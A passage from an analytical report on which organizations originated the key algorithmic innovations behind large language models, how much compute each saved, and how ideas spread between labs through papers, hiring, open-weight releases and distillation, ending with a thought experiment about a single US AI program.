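| University of Edinburgh | 2 | Byte-pair encoding, RMSNorm |
| Stanford University | 2 | FlashAttention, warp specialization |
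| DeepMind | 1 | Chinchilla scaling laws |
| OpenAI | 1 | Fill-in-the-middle training |
| Zhuiyi | 1 | Rotary position encoding |
| Graphcore, ServiceNow, Sea AI Lab | 1 each | 8-bit number formats, and two ways to keep chips busy |
| University of Freiburg | 1 | AdamW |
| UC Berkeley | 1 | Splitting long texts among chips |
| DataComp consortium | 1 | Finishing training on high-quality data |

A few of these innovations could be assigned differently. LLM.int8(), a method for calculating with less precise numbers, had a first author at the University of Washington. Crediting it to the university instead of Meta would make Meta's total five. The DataComp consortium, which Barnett classified as academic, included researchers from Apple and Toyota as well as universities.

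Meta and DeepSeek rank high partly because Barnett chose their models to study. Companies tend to use and cite their own work, and Barnett points out that five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own. Excluding the nine innovations that only their developer used leaves 27. Of those, Google has six, or seven including DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft have three each, and Meta has two. Zhuiyi is the only Chinese organization left.

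Barnett found only five innovations in both families of models: the transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, rotary position encoding and ZeRO. They came from Google, Edinburgh, Freiburg, Zhuiyi and Microsoft, five organizations in four countries. The true overlap is larger, because DeepSeek-V3 also uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which Barnett recorded only for Llama. Developers don't cite everything they use, especially once a method is standard.

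OpenAI's single entry is a method of teaching a model to fill a gap in a text by moving the missing passage to the end. One entry greatly understates OpenAI's influence. Barnett left out post-training, including human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's scaling laws aren't on the list because DeepMind's had replaced them. The list also omits OpenAI's decision to pretrain a transformer on general text and keep enlarging it.

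### What the lesser-known innovations do

Byte-pair encoding determines which pieces of words become tokens. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at Edinburgh adapted it for translation in 2015 from an older file-compression method. Their version starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair. If a text contains "the" ten times, "then" four times and "hen" three times, the pair "h" and "e" occurs 17 times, more than any other, so "he" becomes a token. The most common pair is then "t" and "he", which makes "the" a token. "Then" is now two tokens, "the" and "n". Common words end up as single tokens, and the model can still spell out a word that was not in its training text.

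Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi published in 2021, marks each token's position in a text by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with position. The 2017 transformer instead added a pattern of numbers to each token's vector. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), and each position adds 10 degrees. At positions 5 and 3, the angles are 50 and 30 degrees, so the dot product is the cosine of 20 degrees, or 0.94. At positions 105 and 103, it is also 0.94. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Real models rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds.

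Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at Freiburg developed AdamW in 2017 to correct a problem with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter by its own step size. Developers usually also shrink all parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. Adam was commonly combined with this shrinking in a way that let its step sizes distort the amount of shrinking. AdamW applies the shrinking separately.

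FlashAttention makes attention faster without changing its result. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention head calculates a table of 64 million scores, and moving that table in and out of a chip's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, processed the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory, and kept running totals so that softmax still gave the correct result. About five months earlier, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had shown how to avoid storing the whole table, and their method is also on Barnett's list.

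Much of the list concerns ways to spread training over many chips. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip must store the parameter, its latest adjustment and Adam's records of earlier ones. A model with 7.5 billion parameters needs 120 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an NVIDIA H100, a standard training chip since 2022. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy. Microsoft's ZeRO divides one copy among the chips. With 64 chips, each stores about 2 gigabytes and fetches the rest as needed. NVIDIA's tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer, and Google's GPipe puts different layers on different chips.

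DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory during text generation by compressing the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Uncompressed, these would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer of DeepSeek-V3. The model instead stores a vector of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from that. Google's grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, saves memory more simply by having several attention heads share the same keys and values.

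### Components adopted in 2025 and 2026

Several of the components in Barnett's list already have competitors. In late 2024, the independent researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon, an alternative to AdamW, while competing in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as quickly as possible. The adjustment to a layer in one training step is a table of numbers, in which a few patterns usually dominate. Muon rescales the table so that all the patterns have about the same strength. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and later used it for its Kimi models. The US company Arcee also used it for its largest model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

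Most of the other changes make long texts cheaper to process:

| Component | What it does | First published by | Earlier work it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | Lets the model turn down the output of an attention head | Alibaba, 2025 | Gates in recurrent networks |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Keeps a fixed-size table of keys and values and corrects old entries | Moonshot, 2025 | A 2024 design from MIT and NVIDIA, and the 2021 rule by Schlag and colleagues |
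| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Scores earlier tokens cheaply, then applies full attention only to the best matches | DeepSeek, 2025 | Sparse attention from OpenAI and others |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Replace the single residual connection with several parallel ones | DeepSeek, 2025 | A 2024 design from ByteDance |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used a similar fixed-size table before Moonshot did. According to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), Alibaba's version makes all the stored information in an attention head fade at one rate, while Moonshot's sets a separate rate for each channel of the vectors.

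Developers now combine these components freely. According to Raschka (2026) in *Blog and Notes*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of a gated form of DeepSeek's compressed attention. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced those 24 layers with a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Solar Open 2, from the South Korean company Upstage, alternates three layers of Kimi Delta Attention with one layer of Google's grouped-query attention.

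An updated Barnett count would therefore include many more Chinese innovations than the six he counted. It would also exaggerate the change, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest downloadable models, and only the developers of such models describe their designs in this much detail.

### Which innovations saved the most computation?

A count gives the transformer the same weight as fill-in-the-middle training. Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT-based team that compared transformers with recurrent networks, instead estimated each innovation's compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. They added up the progress between 2012 and 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

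| Step | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From recurrent networks to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From OpenAI's scaling rule to DeepMind's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares have to be calculated from logarithms. If two innovations each save a factor of ten, the total is 100 and each gets half the credit. Here the natural logarithms of 352 and 3.7 add up to 7.2, and that of 3,360 is 8.1, so the first two steps account for 88%. The remaining 2.6× includes a rough estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts, which the team took from other studies.

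In the individual tests, some well-known innovations contributed little by this measure. In a small transformer, SwiGLU, a change to the small network after attention, improved efficiency by 17%, and rotary encoding improved it by 44% over the 2017 method. The difference between Adam and AdamW was negligible. The savings also overlap. When the team reversed four improvements together, including SwiGLU and rotary encoding, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results would give 3.55. Adding up the gains each organization reports for its own innovation would therefore overstate total progress.

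The 352× is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, which took three days to train on eight chips. Their error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for recurrent networks, so every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over a recurrent network by about 2.4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected that an earlier version of the study extended a trend like this over five orders of magnitude.

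A small error in the exponents greatly changes the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of the innovations is much more reliable than the total.

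The 3.7× gain for DeepMind's correction was calculated from a formula, not measured in an experiment. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, OpenAI's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and training tokens would reach the same error with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 3.7 times less. Gundlach and colleagues used the original version of that formula. Epoch AI's corrected version gives a gain of about 2.4×, which would leave the combined share of the two steps almost unchanged. The calculation also assumes that developers followed OpenAI's rule before 2022, and the team says it is unclear how many did.

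Credit also depends on the starting point. Google's transformer accounts for 72% of the progress if the starting point is a recurrent network. It accounts for none if the starting point is the 2017 transformer itself, and DeepMind's correction then makes up more than half of the remaining gain of about ten. Crediting the transformer to Google also treats it as a single invention, although attention, residual connections and layer normalization came from elsewhere.

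The measure excludes innovations that save time or memory but not arithmetic, such as FlashAttention and ZeRO, even though developers could hardly have trained today's models without some version of them.

### How much compute do new ideas take?

Barnett mainly asked whether limits on computing power would stop researchers from finding new methods. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute behind the experiments in the original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

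Judging by his figures, researchers often needed little compute. Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about a month at 40% of its top speed. These include six of the seven academic innovations. Nine of the 18 took negligible compute, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, NVIDIA tested one of its methods on chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s.

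The transformer was the most valuable innovation and also one of those that took the least compute to develop. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or little more than a day on one H100. DeepMind's scaling experiments took about 2,600 times as much. Gundlach's results help explain the difference. The transformer was already several times as efficient as a recurrent network at a very small scale, so its inventors could see its value without using much compute. OpenAI's mistake wasted a lot of compute only in large models, and DeepMind had to train many of them to measure the waste.

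Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, emphasizes scale more. His team at the University of Chicago tested several innovations on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5×, while published estimates for the transformer at large scale were 10× to 50×. Josephson concludes that the biggest improvements need a lot of compute to develop and validate. For the transformer, this seems true of measuring the full benefit but not of making the discovery, given how little Google spent.

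However, discoveries that take little compute have become rarer. On Barnett's list, 15 of the 22 innovations from before 2023 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, but only three of the 14 from 2023 and 2024 did, and all three concern how to divide work among chips. Four of DeepSeek's five innovations took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP, or several years on one H100. Barnett found that the compute behind innovations that needed a significant amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this trend continues, the median for such innovations will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

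Part of this increase may reflect how companies test ideas rather than how much compute they need to find them. DeepSeek tried its small experts on models with 2 billion parameters before training much larger ones, and Barnett's total includes the larger runs. He also notes that researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. On the other hand, his figures leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, so finding a good idea takes more compute than his figures show. Muon, an important recent method, began with very small models, although many developers weren't convinced until Moonshot tested it on larger ones.

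### Data, post-training and closed models

Only three or four of Barnett's 36 innovations concern the choice or preparation of training text, and Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this leaves out the main source of improvement. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes most of the difference to better data. He says his argument rests on experience rather than measurement, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

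Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model designs with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better designs gave a 3.7× gain. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change.

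The models were also tiny. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from carefully filtered text, while large ones can learn from almost everything and need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. They add that many design changes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Their result is therefore good evidence that counts of designs and algorithms leave out something important, but weak evidence that data mattered three times as much at the frontier.

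Including data in the counts would also add other organizations. Among the public datasets of this period, the Pile came from the volunteer group EleutherAI, FineWeb-Edu from the company Hugging Face, and Ultra-FineWeb largely from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. None of them appears in Barnett's list or Cottier's. The leading companies keep most of their own datasets secret and also pay outside firms for examples written by experts. Millidge puts the annual revenue of two such firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each.

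Counting more post-training innovations would improve OpenAI's position most. Cottier and colleagues included human feedback, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, but their study ended in June 2023, before OpenAI released o1, the first successful reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. If that is right, the move was a bigger step than the Chinchilla correction.

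Closed models are the largest gap in these counts. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4 because OpenAI had published too little about it, and Barnett examined only models that anyone can download. Anthropic has no innovation in any of the three studies, even though it develops some of the strongest models. Josephson quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute, most of them saving about 1.2×, some about 2× and a few about 10×. A single unpublished gain of 10× would save more compute than DeepMind's correction and all the smaller innovations in Gundlach's table combined.

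## How did ideas pass between organizations, and do they still?

Most of the six methods spread through published papers. Ideas have also moved with researchers who changed employers, through models and code that anyone can download, and through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The leading American companies have published less about their methods since 2023. Even so, the best downloadable models are only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measures. Either many ideas still pass between organizations, or rivals are discovering the same things independently.

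### Papers

OpenAI built the first GPT largely from methods in Google's papers, a year after the transformer paper came out. Published papers and researchers changing employers overlap as channels even in this case, because Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT's four authors, had worked at Google before helping to found OpenAI.

Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. DeepMind was able to correct OpenAI's scaling rule, and Epoch AI was able to correct DeepMind's, because OpenAI and DeepMind had published their results.

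A company can help its rivals without publishing its methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it too, an effect it compares to the four-minute mile. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Earlier, a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

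Developers need to experiment even when they know that something works. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### People

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 included Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws; and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Anyone could read the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3, but few people had run experiments that large. Amodei may also have brought some of Baidu's experience with scaling to OpenAI, and then to Anthropic.

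Noam Shazeer's career shows how much companies will pay for such experience. He joined Google in 2000 and worked on spelling correction for its search engine (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). By 2021 he had co-written the transformer paper and Google's main papers on mixture-of-experts. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had also pushed for a chatbot that Google chose not to develop aggressively. Quartz (2026) reports that they left that year and started a chatbot company, Character.AI.

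In August 2024, Google made a deal worth about $2.7 billion that required Shazeer to return and gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. Character.AI could still license it to others, so Google was probably paying mostly for the people. Thirty of the startup's roughly 130 employees also joined Google to work on its Gemini models, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years.

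John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic two days later. That same month, NVIDIA hired a startup's team, including Ashish Vaswani, the first-named author of the transformer paper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributes such people's value to things papers and code don't contain, including judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. A researcher also remembers what failed, which can save a new employer a lot of compute.

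Anyone can read a published paper, but staff moves probably spread ideas mainly among the richest companies, because researchers tend to go where the money and computers are. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some people do leave the largest companies for smaller ones, including some who moved from OpenAI to Mistral.

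### Downloadable models and code

Many models that people call "open source" are only partly open. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-we ​ight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. An open-source release also includes the training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models do. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that a standard definition of open source requires.

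People who download a model can see the design of its network and build on it, as the STaR researchers did with GPT-J and Moonshot did with DeepSeek's compressed attention. Developers mostly don't share how they chose and prepared the training text, which may matter as much as the design.

Downloadable models help large companies as well as small ones. OpenAI and Google can download DeepSeek's models, but they don't release their own best models.

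Openness also depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models, but Meta offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only as a service. Baidu had been committed to closed models until it released ERNIE 4.5 for download, and it cited DeepSeek as a reason for the change.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer acquire some of a rival's results without learning the methods behind them. For example, a model trained on a stronger model's carefully reasoned answers learns to reason in a similar way.

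DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's on examples generated with R1. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME) and on a set of difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
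| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens are enough for this. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. But the developer needs a good pretrained model to start from, and the smaller that model is, the more capability is lost.

More accusations followed David Sacks's over R1. By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. The estimate doesn't show how many of those tokens MiniMax used for training or how much its models improved.

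Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. Several Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of the American leaders, so on this estimate distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also can't replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own mistakes. A company can also stop rivals from distilling its best model by not releasing it.

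### What companies no longer publish

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper listed the model's size, number of layers and sources of training text. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included test results but omitted the model's size and design, the compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Google DeepMind reportedly became stricter about publishing two years later. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a *Financial Times* report, based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that papers faced more vetting and bureaucracy before publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considers strategic must wait six months, and that one current researcher couldn't imagine Google releasing the transformer paper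 now.

If Google had delayed the transformer paper by six months and OpenAI had still taken a year to respond, GPT would have appeared in December 2018, two months after Google's BERT instead of four months before it. The best downloadable models now trail the leading models by less than six months on several measures, so a six-month publication delay could last as long as a company's whole lead.

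Anthropic has withheld information even from a published safety assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. The company evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't, although METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

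### How far behind are downloadable models?

If secrecy were working well, the gap between closed and downloadable models should be growing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached a downloadable model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

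The gap is smallest on the day of a release and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. The R1 figure is the time since OpenAI had announced o1.

Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from its earlier figure of three months for 2023 to 2025. It counts a downloadable model as having caught up when the difference in scores could be due to chance. If the model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because downloadable models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public, and companies don't always release their best models.

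The gap also varies by task. Mozilla puts it at about 4.4 months when measured by the length of task a model can complete. For skills used in cyberattacks and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures don't directly measure how fast ideas travel, because the gap also depends on compute, data and distillation. But three or four months is very little time to copy a rival's methods. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run, and a developer would first have to work out what those methods were. So Moonshot must have had most of the necessary methods before Claude Fable 5.1 came out, whether from papers, from former colleagues or from its own work. Stricter secrecy since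 2023 has at most lengthened the gap a little.

### How much do private methods add?

If closed companies have important private methods, their models should do better than their compute would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and corrected them for guessing. They then fitted the formula

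ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which, unlike a percentage, has no upper limit. The "period" term is the same for all models from about the same year and captures progress that developers share. The "company" term is the same for all of a company's models and captures its private advantages, such as better data or a stronger model to distil from. The "model" term captures whatever remains.

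Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Shared progress added 0.69 between the first and last of the three periods. That is the same gain as from about 7.5 times more compute, since 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, which company built the model explains about 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. Nearly half remains unexplained. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

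Compute matters far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

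One paper concludes that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Private methods seem to help more with making small models efficient. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally.

The 80 to 90% figure depends on some doubtful inputs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the team used an outside estimate that works out to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution would be 2.2 by the same formula, still the largest item.

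Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5, about twice as much as shared progress. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, counts all of its parameters instead of only the active ones, so it is about 18 times too high. With that corrected and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than shared progress. The study thus counts the savings from mixture-of-experts as extra compute, which also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

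The estimates for individual companies are least certain where private methods would matter most. OpenAI appears to use compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times. Anthropic's estimate is about as uncertain. Microsoft and NVIDIA have much clearer advantages, of about 60 times, but NVIDIA's is hard to interpret. It made Minitron 4B, the most efficient major-developer model at the 15% threshold, by cutting down one of its larger models and distilling the larger model into the smaller one. Minitron's compute figure corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so it evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

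The result for shared progress isn't firm either. In the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives about 2.2 times instead of 7.5, which isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress. "Shared" also means only that models improved at about the same time, and developers might have read the same papers, distilled the same model or made the same discovery in secret.

The study rests mainly on one test. On a separate set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was higher, at 11 times, and compute explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis excludes ten reasoning models, including o1. With those models included, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Practically all the models are transformers, so the comparison doesn't capture the most valuable shared idea, even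 though the transformer is part of the reason compute improves performance as much as it does.

### Can outsiders credit a private method?

In practice, any developer with enough chips can still use the six methods. Public papers describe all of them, along with many refinements from DeepSeek, Moonshot and universities. But the leading companies' recent refinements, their data and the details of how they train reasoning models are mostly private.

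Outsiders can sometimes credit a company with a result, such as OpenAI with o1, but they can't tell whether OpenAI had something like GRPO before DeepSeek published it. Even if OpenAI described its method now, it would need dated records to prove that it came first.

Measures of efficiency don't solve the problem, because a company that gets more from its compute might have a new algorithm, cleaner data or a better model to distil from. An estimate like OpenAI's doesn't even establish how large the advantage is. An evaluator with inside access, such as METR, could check more, but the company may not let it publish its findings. A discovery that one company keeps secret may therefore be named after a rival, and histories of recent work will overstate the contribution of the companies that still publish.

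## Would a single program have missed these ideas?

A single US program that began in 2017 would have included the originators of at least half of the main methods published since then. Its researchers could have read about the other methods, as long as the inventors kept publishing. But most of those outside inventors built on papers or models from Google and OpenAI, which a secret program would have withheld. Even a program that employed the right people could have spent its money on a rival idea.

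### The argument

The history of the six methods suggests an argument against such a program:

1. The main innovations came from many organizations.
2. A single program would have lost some of those sources.
3. Nobody inside would soon have found the same things.
4. Progress would therefore have been slower.

The innovations came from many organizations. Attention came from Montreal, mixture-of-experts from MIT and Toronto, and learning from people's comparisons from France and Germany. But the most valuable innovations came from fewer places. Google's transformer and DeepMind's scaling correction account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and both laboratories belonged to the same parent company.

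How many sources a program would lose is harder to say, partly because it can lose one in several ways.

### Three ways to lose an idea

A program can leave an inventor outside, decline to fund the idea, or keep secret the work that the inventor needed to read.

Leaving inventors outside a single program does little harm if they keep working and publishing. Meta never employed the team at Zhuiyi that developed rotary position encoding, but it could use the method in Llama 3 because the team had published it. The program does harm when it also takes the staff, chips or money that outsiders need. Exclusion can even lead people to better inventions. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that James Watt's broad patents drove rival engineers to try other kinds of steam engine, and that one of these made steam power practical.

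A program can also reject an idea from one of its own members. In late 2018, BERT was outscoring GPT, so a director who had money for only one very large model would have had good reason to choose BERT. OpenAI kept enlarging GPT because it had its own budget and didn't need Google's agreement. Any US program would have included both companies, so its membership list wouldn't have shown that GPT had been passed over.

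Secrecy does its damage more slowly, because researchers can't build on or correct work they haven't read. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that DeepSeek had built its new ideas on top of other people's work, in a post that Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* quotes. If Google and OpenAI had stopped publishing in 2017, they would have had fewer outside papers to read a few years later, even if outsiders had published everything they found.

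Politics has separated researchers in this way before. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes a study of the First World War that found the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics also grew less alike each year, so neither side was simply rediscovering what the other had found. American and Soviet mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and no one he asked in America could help. Around 1990 he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

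### A thought experiment

The comparison below is a thought experiment based on publication dates, because no published study tests how a single AI program would have fared. Suppose the US government had merged frontier AI research into one program on 1 January 2017, 2020 or 2024. A narrow program includes only US companies and the laboratories they own, including DeepMind. A wide program adds universities and laboratories in the United States and allied countries. Both exclude Chinese companies and people working on their own.

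The table lists 14 methods in order of publication. The "next known source" is the next group to publish something close to the same method, whether or not it had seen the first group's work. The last column applies only when the first source is outside.

| Method | First source | Which program includes it? | Next known source, and gap | Could the program have read about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
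| Transformer, June 2017 | Google | Both | None | |
| RLHF with deep networks, June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Both | Groups working on text, about 2 years | |
| Power laws for neural language models, December 2017 | Baidu | Neither | MIT-led team and OpenAI, about 2 years | Yes |
| Pretrained transformer, June 2018 | OpenAI | Both | Google, 4 months | |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer, June 2020 | Google | Both | None independent | |
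| Step-by-step prompting, July 2020 | GPT-3 users | Neither | Google and MIT, about 16 months | Only if the public could use GPT-3 |
| Rotary position encoding, April 2021 | Zhuiyi | Neither | None | Only if Google had published the transformer |
| Corrected scaling rule, March 2022 | DeepMind | Both | None | |
| Training on a model's own correct reasoning, March 2022 | Stanford and Google | Both | OpenAI, about the same time | |
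| Direct preference optimization, May 2023 | Stanford | Wide only | None | Only if OpenAI had published RLHF |
| Small experts, January 2024 | DeepSeek | Neither | None | Only if Google had published its mixtures |
| Compressed attention, May 2024 | DeepSeek | Neither | None | Only if Google had published the transformer |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, September 2024 | OpenAI | Both | DeepSeek and Moonshot, 4 months | |
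| Muon, late 2024 | Keller Jordan and collaborators | Neither | None | Only if OpenAI had released GPT-2 |

Counting only the methods that appeared after each starting date gives these totals:

| Start | Program | Later methods | First source inside | First source outside, a later one inside | First source outside, no other known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Narrow | 14 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2017 | Wide | 14 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
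| 2020 | Narrow | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2020 | Wide | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | Either | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Including universities and allied laboratories adds only one method, mainly because universities made their largest contributions before 2017. If the narrow program had also excluded DeepMind because it is in London, it would have missed the corrected scaling rule too.

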